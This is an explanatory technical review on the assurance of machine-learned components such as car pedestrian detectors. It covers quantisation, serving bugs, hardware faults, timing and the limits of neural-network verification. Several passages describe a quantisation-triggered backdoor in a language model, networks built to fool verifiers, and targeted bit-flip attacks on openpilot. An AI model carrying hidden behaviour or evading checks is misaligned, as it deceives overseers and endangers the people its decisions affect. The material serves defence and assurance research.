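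Sensor effects also combine with the effects of later processing. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested crowd-counting programs on clean and degraded images, before and after converting the programs to 8-bit numbers. Conversion made the programs less sensitive to degraded images in 60 of 104 comparisons and more sensitive in the other 44. The typical change was about two percentage points. A manufacturer therefore can't test the original detector on dirty-lens pictures, test the converted one on clean pictures, and assume that the combined effect is the sum of the two.

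### Converting the weights

Training usually produces weights of 16 or 32 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes the most common version, post-training quantisation, in which developers convert a finished model without further training.

A simple 8-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step to recover the approximate weight. The step is the largest absolute weight divided by 127. For the weights 0.437, −0.128, 0.043 and 1.27, the step is 0.01, the stored numbers are 44, −13, 4 and 127, and the recovered weights are 0.44, −0.13, 0.04 and 1.27. If the last weight is 12.7 instead, the step becomes 0.1 and the other three weights are recovered less precisely, as 0.4, −0.1 and 0.

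The same problem can affect outputs. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a cucumber detector output its box coordinates (0 to 640) and its confidence (0 to 1) in one block of numbers with a shared step of 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 is about a tenth of a step, so it rounded to zero and the detector never found anything. No other shared step would have worked, because one small enough to register 0.85 is too small for 255 levels to reach 640. The converted detector was also the fastest the study measured on that computer. Keeping the output layers at full precision restored the detections but reduced its speed somewhat.

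A loss of accuracy in a detector is easier to miss than a failure to detect anything. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) converted a detector that finds people in aerial video and compared two ways of choosing the steps. One left the detector's accuracy score almost unchanged, at 0.694 against 0.702 before conversion. The other, the software library's default, gave 0.361 with the same weights and no warning. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) found that a large model for detecting pedestrians and cyclists lost 23% of its average precision at 8 bits and scored below two much smaller models.

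Conversion can also change the balance between missed detections and false alarms. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a satellite ship detector raised no more false alarms after conversion, but the share of ships it found fell by about eight percentage points. Its confidence scores had dropped, so more ships fell below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold can recover most of the loss. If the same thing happened to a car's automatic braking system and the carmaker kept the old threshold, the system would miss more people but brake needlessly no more often, so complaints from drivers would not reveal the problem.

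### When the average holds and something else gives way

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized language model that still writes well can skip a new safety test. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion parameters. It measured quality by how coherent the text was and how closely it matched reference answers. One safety measure was how often a model refused harmful requests.

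In ten combinations, refusals fell by between 11 and 68 percentage points. Quality improved or dropped by no more than two points in nine of them, and dropped by slightly more than two in the tenth. The 68-point fall was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose main quality score rose by more than eight points. A score that rises that much when a model loses three quarters of its bits is probably a poor measure of quality, which is another reason not to rely on it.

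The number of bits only partly explained the ten cases. No format with five or more bits accounted for any of them, and two 4-bit methods accounted for seven, but a third 4-bit format accounted for none. Using language models to judge the refusals is a weakness, although all ten cases remained after a second judge relabelled 11,470 answers.

Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out in an overall score. In one 3-bit conversion that *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examined, a language model's preference for stereotypes rose by about six points for men and fell by about four for women, so the overall figure hardly moved. *FairQuant* (2026) similarly found that 4-bit conversion of image classifiers for skin conditions could make results less reliable for some patient groups even when average accuracy held up. In one network, though, average accuracy itself fell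 to 3.0% with four bits for every weight. A method that gave the more sensitive parts more bits, for an average of 4.12, reached 53.6%.

These studies show that the overall score cannot rule out that the braking system's converted detector would miss pedestrians at night. They do not show that it would, because none of them tested pedestrian detection at night. The manufacturer therefore has to run the converted detector through the same scene-by-scene tests as the original. Testing only the original could also miss sabotage. *Jagged Robustness* cites an attack in which a language model behaves well at full precision but turns malicious when quantised.

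### The software around the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how three bugs, none of them in the model weights, made the company's Claude models give worse answers for several weeks.

From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change to how the company spread its traffic then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

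On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some generated programs had obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug involved two faults. In the first, the model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. This exposed the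 second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. Whether it failed could depend on which operations had run just before, or on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. Anthropic says these did not catch the bugs partly because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. It also says that the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports did not show a single cause, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

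An average score can easily miss a fault like this, as a rough calculation shows. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and a quarter of those get a wrong answer as a result, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. A benchmark on which the model normally scores 90% would need about 90,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors. A test that bypassed the faulty routing would not have shown the drop at all. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

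Much of this case does not apply to a car, because it involved a chatbot service. A car's braking system does not choose among servers or sample words, but it does have a compiler, optimisations that trade precision for speed, and inherited code whose purpose may have been forgotten. Like Claude, it can also recover from some errors. If the tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses in one picture, a detector that starts missing objects twice as often may still pass every braking test on the track, with much less margin than before. Engineers need to measure the detector's own output as well as whether the car stops.

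Conversion tools can also fail without reporting an error. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), a study of 8-bit models on embedded and automotive chips, describes one that reported success after producing an invalid network.

### Flipped bits and defective chips

A single-precision number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives 0.50000006, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the 8-bit scheme above, the largest change a single flip can make to the stored number 44 is to −84, which changes the weight from 0.44 to −0.84. *TreeFI* (2026) uses these differences to reduce the work of testing networks for such faults, by grouping values that flips affect in similar ways and testing a sample from each group.

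Bit flips can come from cosmic radiation, electrical noise or low voltage. A flip in a stored weight affects every picture until the weights are reloaded, while a flip in a value that the chip is about to overwrite affects one picture at most.

Fault injection means causing such errors on purpose to see their effects. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people use in real cars, by running it in a simulator and flipping two bits in its network's weights. They chose two because the usual error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in a word but not two.

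| | No fault | Two random flips | Two chosen flips at a chosen moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to the car ahead | 0% | 0.5% | 42.25% |
| Left the lane | 1% | 1% | 76% |
| Hit the car ahead | 0% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Side collision | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Flipping random pairs of bits barely made a difference, while a search through the most influential weights found pairs that caused a crash in most runs. The network has over 53 billion possible pairs, so radiation would be very unlikely to hit one of the worst, but an attacker who can alter the memory could target them. The random tests may also understate the risk, because they flipped only sign bits, while the search also found damaging exponent bits, and a few hundred runs can't establish that a rate is zero. The usual error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits but can't repair them, so a car could limit the harm by reloading its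 weights when this happens.

Manufacturing defects can also make chips give wrong results. In silent data corruption, a program finishes with no sign of an error, but its output is wrong. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres corrupt data silently. Their estimates range from 318 to 1,857 across platforms, and they regard these as lower bounds. About 5,000 per million have some defect that the factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects.

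A typical defective processor among those tested gave one wrong output about every 1,200 hours of checking (820,000 per billion hours). The rate for defective machine-learning chips was similar. These chips fail repeatedly, but not every time they run the same program, because voltage, temperature and the chip's internal state vary. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found in service.

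If the same rates applied to a million cars that each drove for an hour a day, about 1,000 cars would have a bad chip, and together the cars would produce a little under one wrong output a day. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because chips for cars differ from chips for data centres and most wrong outputs would not cause a missed pedestrian. Changing suppliers can also introduce silent corruption. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the problems Meta had to resolve after adding a second manufacturer's GPUs to its model-training fleet.

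Injecting one or two flipped bits may not imitate a defective chip well. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU for more than three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting flips. Some faults turned results into zeros or infinities, and errors tended to appear in regular patterns across neighbouring calculations. Flipping isolated bits is a reasonable model of radiation in memory, but it may understate the effect of a faulty arithmetic unit on a network.

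### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched its nose down for four or five seconds with the autopilot on. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports US investigators' preliminary findings that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The resulting recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a software update to one of the onboard computers had introduced the weakness. Airlines had to restore the previous version or replace the computer before the next passenger flight. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), in the worst case the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, could move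 violently enough to exceed the structure's limits.

The cause remains uncertain. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, notes that no burst of solar particles was under way that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the update added a function that the aircraft's other computers did not cross-check, and that the software did too little to protect its critical data. Daniels helped to write the main standard for aircraft software, but says this is a guess. The US investigation was still open when he wrote.

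No learned component was involved. Bit flips are an old hazard, and aircraft engineers have standard defences against them. Daniels describes working on the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The team used a hazard analysis to identify the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software restored it from the others.

Nobody knows what each of the detector's 7.5 million weights is for, so no comparable analysis can pick out the critical ones. Weights are in one respect easier to protect than the tracker's variables, because they never change in use. The car can regularly compute a checksum, a short number that depends on all the weights, and reload them if it differs from the stored value. This does not protect against errors in the arithmetic itself. The same check would be worth doing in an aircraft. SIDC relays an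 estimate that memory at flight altitude could have had about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. The detector's weights take up 30 megabytes in single precision, so at that rate they would have almost two errors an hour before any correction.

It was also obvious that something was wrong with the A320, whereas a flipped bit in a detector's weights might only make it slightly less able to detect people on the left of the image.

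### Right answers that arrive late

A correct detection that arrives after the car should have braked is a failure. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software therefore establish a worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware for any permitted input and hardware state. They either analyse the code paths and processor behaviour, or measure execution times and add a margin. They then check that the whole chain from camera to brakes meets its deadline.

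In most detectors, the neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every picture, which makes its running time easier to predict. The steps after the network can vary more, because many detectors compare candidate boxes in pairs to remove overlapping duplicates. Ten boxes make 45 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so a picture of a crowded crossing can take the longest to process.

Contention, where programs compete for the same hardware, is a bigger problem. The chip that runs the pedestrian detector may also run networks that find lane markings and track the driver's eyes. Suppose the detector takes 20 milliseconds on its own. If it has to wait 12 milliseconds for another network to finish, and then takes 25 because another program is using the same memory, the result arrives after 37. The waiting time depends on when the other programs start, so engineers may never see the worst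 combination in testing. Running safety-critical work at fixed times, or on its own chip, makes it much easier to establish an upper bound on the total time, but leaves hardware idle.

Heat can add to the delay. If the chip halves its clock speed because it is too hot, a calculation limited by that clock takes 40 milliseconds instead of 20, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between pictures. A detector that processes every picture then falls another 7 milliseconds behind with each one. After 30 pictures, it is reporting where people were about a fifth of a second earlier, and a car travelling at 70 km/h covers almost four metres in that time. Skipping pictures and always processing the latest one works better.

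An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal timing problems, because it sets no limit on how long each answer takes. *Is INT8 Portable?* describes a set-up that listed the fast chip as available but silently ran the network on the ordinary processor. Fixing this cut the median time from 11.83 milliseconds to 0.41. A test with a loose deadline would also have missed the mistake. The median is also a poor guide to the worst case. If one picture in 10,000 takes too long, the median is unaffected, but at 30 pictures a second the delay occurs every five or six minutes.

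### A changed world

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, write that conventional software usually changes through planned releases, while learned models can get worse as their surroundings change. The model's weights stay the same between updates, but they fit the new conditions less well.

Suppose the detector misses 3% of people on foot and 30% of people on electric scooters. If 1% of the people it should detect are on scooters, it misses 3.3% overall. If that share rises to 10%, it misses 5.7%, even though its miss rate for each group is unchanged.

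The tracker can also miss scooter riders, because a programmer may have written it to discard as noise any pedestrian who moves faster than 15 km/h. An engineer who hears about scooters can find that limit in the code, raise it and test the change in an afternoon. The detector has no such limit, so the engineer has to collect pictures of riders, train new weights and then test them on everything else.

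Moving to another site can degrade performance far more than the scooters do in this example. For the eye-disease graders that Boumeshed and colleagues trained, agreement with the reference grades fell by more than half on photographs from another source. Those were research models tested on stored photographs that specialists had already graded. Such a comparison is seldom available for a product in service, because nobody labels the pictures it processes. The manufacturer may have to pay people to label a sample from each new site to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

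### Which of these problems are new?

Most of these effects predate machine learning. Conventional programs also depend on sensors, compilers, memory, deadlines and assumptions about the world. SIDC describes a Qantas Airbus A330 that pitched down violently in 2008, injuring over 100 people, after one of its data units sent false spikes. Investigators found that two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could mislead the flight-control software, and Airbus rewrote that part of the software.

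Converting software to use less precise numbers is only partly a new problem. Engineers have long done this with control programs, but they could calculate how much error each step would add and how it would affect the result. For a quantised network, they can bound the error in each weight without knowing whether the network will become worse at detecting cyclists, children or anyone at all. The network's sensitivity to image changes that look harmless is a newer problem, since a person would not fail to recognise a pedestrian because of a different camera.

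The larger difference is that the old problems are harder to notice in a machine-learned component. If a compiler bug affects the brake controller, a test with 3.9 seconds to impact fails at once because the right answer is known. The detector's requirement is a limit on its miss rate, 7% in SMIRK, so a single miss doesn't reveal a fault. If a fault raises the miss rate from 7% to 9%, engineers need about 650 labelled pedestrians before the increase reaches two standard errors.

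Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by adapting their regression-testing method to compare the deployed program with the reference model on stored pictures, which need no labels. The car could run a few of these pictures each time it starts. This would catch a wrong software version, a bad conversion or a badly damaged chip, and would show whether the answers arrive on time. It would not catch a chip that fails only when hot, and it can't reveal a dirty lens or a new kind of road user, because both programs process the same stored pictures. To detect the last two, the car needs a separate check on its camera's output, and the manufacturer needs new labelled pictures from the roads where its cars now drive.

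## Why a proof about a model may not cover the deployed program

In neural-network verification, programs called verifiers prove statements about every input in a given range, including pictures that nobody will ever test. But most verifiers treat the trained model as a function of real numbers, while the program running in the car rounds its calculations, so a proof about the model may not hold for the program.

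### What a verifier proves

The usual statement is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change its label. Let x* be a picture, f(x) the list of scores that the model gives to the possible labels for picture x, and ε the largest change allowed. The verifier tries to prove that

argmax f(x) = argmax f(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here argmax picks the label with the highest score, and ‖x − x*‖ is the distance between the two pictures, measured for instance as the largest change in any pixel. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many pictures to try. For a cut-out of 28 by 28 grey pixels, where each pixel may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴.

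A verifier checks a statement and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the statement holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the statement holds. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular network designs, so the computation required can grow very steeply with network size. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify.

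Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the detector is right. If the detector misses the person in x*, a verifier can prove that it misses them in every nearby picture too. The proof also covers only pictures close to the ones someone has chosen. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, there is usually no mathematical definition of the inputs that can really occur, so engineers approximate them with small regions around the training examples. A picture of a person in fog differs from one of the same person in sunshine by more than one brightness step, so a proof about the region around the sunny picture does not cover the foggy one.

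### Bounds on a single neuron

Interval bound propagation is a simple method of verification that replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Take a neuron with two inputs that computes

max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1),

where x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Then 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and −3x₂ between −0.9 and −0.3, so the output lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The next layer takes that range as its input, and so on up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label cannot change.

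The ranges are wide enough to be safe but often wider than necessary. If a later neuron computes x₁ − x₁, the true answer is 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it does not record that both terms are the same number. The method is therefore sound but not complete. More advanced methods get tighter bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain ranges.

The verifier also computes with rounded numbers. To stay sound, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact real-number result.

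### Bounding the wrong function

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the exact result is the wrong target. Their argument has three premises:

1. A sound verifier proves bounds on f, the model computed with real numbers.
2. The deployed program g rounds after each operation, in an order set by its environment, which includes the chip, the software library and the batch size.
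3. The rounded result can lie outside correct bounds on the exact result.

A proof about f therefore may not hold for g. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for f, and practically sound if they hold for every output that g can produce in its environment. The difference between f and g is called the implementation gap.

The third premise is needed even though the verifier rounds outwards. Consider the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in single precision. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets 2, and then 16,777,218. Both steps are exact, so outward rounding adds nothing and the verifier's range is that single number. A chip that starts with 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 16,777,216. The verifier's range therefore contains the exact sum but not the chip's result. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still be bounding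 the exact sum.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment that allows every order of addition, whichever standard rounding rule it uses. They prove the same for a more cautious method that widens each range a little to allow for rounding.

They also prove that the verifier's interval bounds do contain the deployed program's rounded output if the verifier follows the same order of operations at the same precision. If the order varies, the verifier can still get a valid lower bound from the order that gives the lowest output and a valid upper bound from the order that gives the highest.

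Finding those two orders is difficult. There are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers in pairs, even when a + b and b + a count as the same. Sorting the numbers first does not solve the problem. With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 16,777,222 and adding the smallest first gives 16,777,220, so the descending order does not give the minimum. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is.

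### A test with misleading networks

Researchers built versions of a digit-reading network that work normally under one numerical precision or order of operations and fail under another, to test whether such differences matter in practice. The networks read 98.11% of test digits correctly in their normal state and 0.11% in the other. For one network on a GPU, changing the batch size from one picture to ten switched it between the two states.

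The researchers then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the 100 digits tested.

| What the hidden behaviour depends on | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easiest case | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder case | 6 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest case | 10 of 10 |

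Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the harder case to luck, since a verifier that uses wider ranges or a different order of operations may happen to cover the bad output. The hardest case is weaker evidence of practical danger than the others, because none of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size they tried triggered the bad behaviour. They argue that a guarantee should still cover every order of operations, because nobody can list all the ones a complex environment might use.

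### Do ordinary networks break the guarantee?

These networks show that the guarantee can fail, but because they were adversarial, they provide little evidence of how often it fails for a network that nobody has tampered with.

Even without an attacker, rounding can make a statement that is true of the model false of the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that divides x by |x| + 1. In real arithmetic, its output never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003, because the divisor for the larger input is rounded up.

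Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof about a whole network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used unmodified trained networks and adjusted the brightness of a picture until a verifier could only just prove the network robust on it. They then searched for a nearby picture that the running program labelled differently. They found such pairs for five implementations of the same network on ordinary CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation needed its own search because it had its own pattern of rounding errors.

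*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the size of the problem for a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for total changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than a single brightness step in one pixel, which is about 0.004. At the sizes of change researchers normally use, an automated search found no picture that contradicted a certificate. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that such failures are rare in ordinary networks.

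The results were different when an adversary could choose the weights. One altered digit-reading network was almost as accurate as the original (98.33% against 98.40%), and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. The search contradicted 24 of those certificates. For two other altered networks, it contradicted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

Rounding is therefore less of a risk for a carmaker that trains its own detector than for one that buys a trained network and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. Jia and Rinard also describe this risk to the buyer. The certificate does not distinguish the two cases, because a certifier that assumes real numbers does not check rounding errors.

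### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray also built a certifier that takes rounding into account. It starts from an existing method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let m be the margin by which the top label beats a rival for the original picture, and L the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the picture. The label is safe from that rival if m > Lε. Murray's version requires

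m̂ − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m̂ is the margin that the deployed program computes, E₁ is a bound on its rounding error for the original picture, and E₂ is a bound on its rounding error for any picture within ε. If m̂ is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, then 0.5 is left over, and the certifier approves the picture only if the two rounding bounds add up to less than that.

The rounding bounds rest on a standard result about sums of n products. Apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

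((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This holds for any order of addition, so the certifier does not have to find the worst one. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴, it allows an error of about 3, which covers the 2 that went missing. Szász and colleagues had expected practical soundness to be prohibitively expensive without strong assumptions about the environment. Murray's certifier needs only milliseconds per picture, though it does assume that every operation follows the standard rounding rules.

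For a sum of 784 products, the factor in front is about 0.005% in single precision but about 47% in half precision, a 16-bit format where u is 2⁻¹¹. Murray's certifier approved nothing in half precision.

In single precision, the share of certified inputs fell by only 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points for five of the six networks tested. For the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Comparing the program with a more precise run before deployment raised it to 33.0%. Murray attributes the large drop mainly to the photographs, which contain more numbers and so have a larger overall magnitude relative to the permitted change. Network size was not the cause, since another network of the same design lost only 1.2 points on handwritten characters. These results are discouraging for the pedestrian detector, whose pictures are larger still.

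The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray found. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but only for one order of addition, and it has not checked the program that applies the theory. The theory also does not cover fused operations, chip-specific kernels or low-precision accelerators, any of which a car may use.

Another approach is to verify the program's source code, which specifies the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest, so more than a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong. The largest network tested had 170,000 weights, compared with 7.5 million in SMIRK.

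### Making the arithmetic predictable

Engineers can also change the deployed program to make it easier to reason about. Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as multiples of a fixed step, so adding them means adding whole numbers, which gives the same total in any order unless the total gets too big to store. In the 8-bit scheme described earlier, the largest product of two stored numbers is 127 × 127, or 16,129, and a 32-bit total can hold about 133,000 of these. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a possible route to practically sound verification, because engineers can bound its rounding error. Jia and Rinard likewise recommend quantised networks. The verifier then has to examine the converted network, and the steps between layers have to use whole numbers too.

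The favourable result is usable in a deterministic environment. For example, a car that always processes one picture at a time, with one build of the software on one type of chip, can have a fixed order of operations for a verifier to follow. If the supplier does not document that order, engineers may be able to recover it with FPRev, a measurement tool that *TAO* (2025) mentions. The proof applies only to that build, so the manufacturer would have to repeat it for any new build, even one with the same weights.

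### Model formats and code generators

Developers can follow the exact order of operations only if a document states it. They usually pass a trained model from one tool to another as an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of detail for describing a model.

| Level | What the description settles |
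|---|---|
| Mathematics | Which function each layer computes |
| Number format | How many bits each number has, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| Order of operations | The sequence of every addition and multiplication, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials |
| Hardware | Which arithmetic unit does each step and how it rounds |

ONNX mostly covers the first level. It does not meet the second, because it records number types but does not define the result when, for example, an 8-bit calculation adds 1 to 127.

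The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing queries for verifiers, gave users no way to state which kind of number they meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds number types to the language. A user who wants a real-number analysis must now request it explicitly and so accept that the result may not hold for the running program.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is developing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and several French research institutes among the group's members. The group formed in 2024 and, according to Roy and colleagues, had still not announced a release date in 2026. Jenn (2026) presents the group's initial results in *SONNX* and says the group wants to meet safety needs without departing from the existing standard.

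*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, part of the group's public work, defines a small set of operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, first as mathematics and then as a step-by-step procedure. It includes proofs that the procedure matches the mathematics, and a tool turns the procedure into C code. Critical Software suggests using such code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. The faster code would then be tested but not proved correct. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes networks inside the proof assistant Lean, similarly does not verify the kernels that do the fast arithmetic.

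Aircraft engineers are working with ordinary ONNX files and code generators, which turn a model file into source code. Valot and colleagues use the margin between the trained model's error and the allowed error to limit how far the deployed program can deviate from the model. If the error must stay below 1.0 and the model's largest error in testing is 0.55, the program can deviate by about 0.44 and still pass. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the strictest of eight such requirements allowed a deviation of 0.008. Single-precision code on an embedded processor deviated by at most 0.0000007 over 4,288 test inputs, while a bfloat16 version deviated by 0.02 and failed. These deviations were measured on samples, and Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future work. None of the open-source code generators they considered supported the type of layer in this network,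 so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a design tool that generates code.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses the same approach with standard ONNX and SCADE. It calls the formal definitions behind a safety profile promising, but says their practical value depends on qualified tools to read and write the new format and on qualified code generators that support it.

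## Joining a learned component to conventional software

Even if the detector runs in the car exactly as it did on the test bench, it still has to pass its boxes to a hand-written tracker and brake controller, which work only if the boxes have certain properties. When engineers connect two pieces of conventional software, they write such properties into an interface specification and check that both sides meet it. With a learned component, they can easily check the format of the output, but most of the properties the tracker relies on hold usually, not always.

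### What the tracker relies on

Each bounding box from the detector has coordinates, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A range check can reject a box outside the picture or a score above 1, but not a box that is plausible and wrong. Suppose the tracker calculates distance from the height of the box, assuming that people are 1.7 metres tall, and that someone 50 metres away is 34 pixels tall. If a parked car hides the person's lower half, the box is 17 pixels tall and the tracker puts them at 100 metres. At 70 km/h the estimated time to impact rises from 2.6 seconds to 5.1, so a controller with a four-second threshold doesn't brake. This failure occurs without any coding error, because the formula assumes the whole person is visible and the box is a fair outline of only the part the camera could see.

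The tracker also relies on timing. If the specification calls for ten pictures a second, a programmer may divide each change in distance by 0.1 seconds. When an overloaded chip skips a picture, the distance shrinks by twice as much before the next one, and the tracker calculates double the true closing speed. A time stamp on each picture prevents this error, if the requirements include one.

To calculate speed and direction, the tracker needs at least two positions for the same person, so it has to match a box in one picture with a box in the next. If a label changes from pedestrian to cyclist, the tracker may start again with one position and no direction. Training on single pictures does nothing to keep labels consistent across pictures.

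Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the boxes that score 0.7 contain a person. Even calibrated scores can mislead a tracker that treats successive detections as independent. If it gets three such boxes in a row for the same object, it will put the chance that all three are false at 0.3³, or 2.7%. But a detector that mistakes a life-size figure on a poster for a person in one frame will probably do so in the next two. If most of its errors repeat like this, the chance that all three boxes are false is still close to 30%.

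Developers can avoid some of these mismatches by removing the interface. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts modular driving systems, which can join learned perception to conventional decision-making, with end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. End-to-end systems cost less to develop and avoid the risk that separately built functions will not fit together, but they are less predictable and harder to explain. For assurance, the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits, because engineers lose the tracker and controller that they could have inspected.

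### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

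| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
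| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman when she was almost 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

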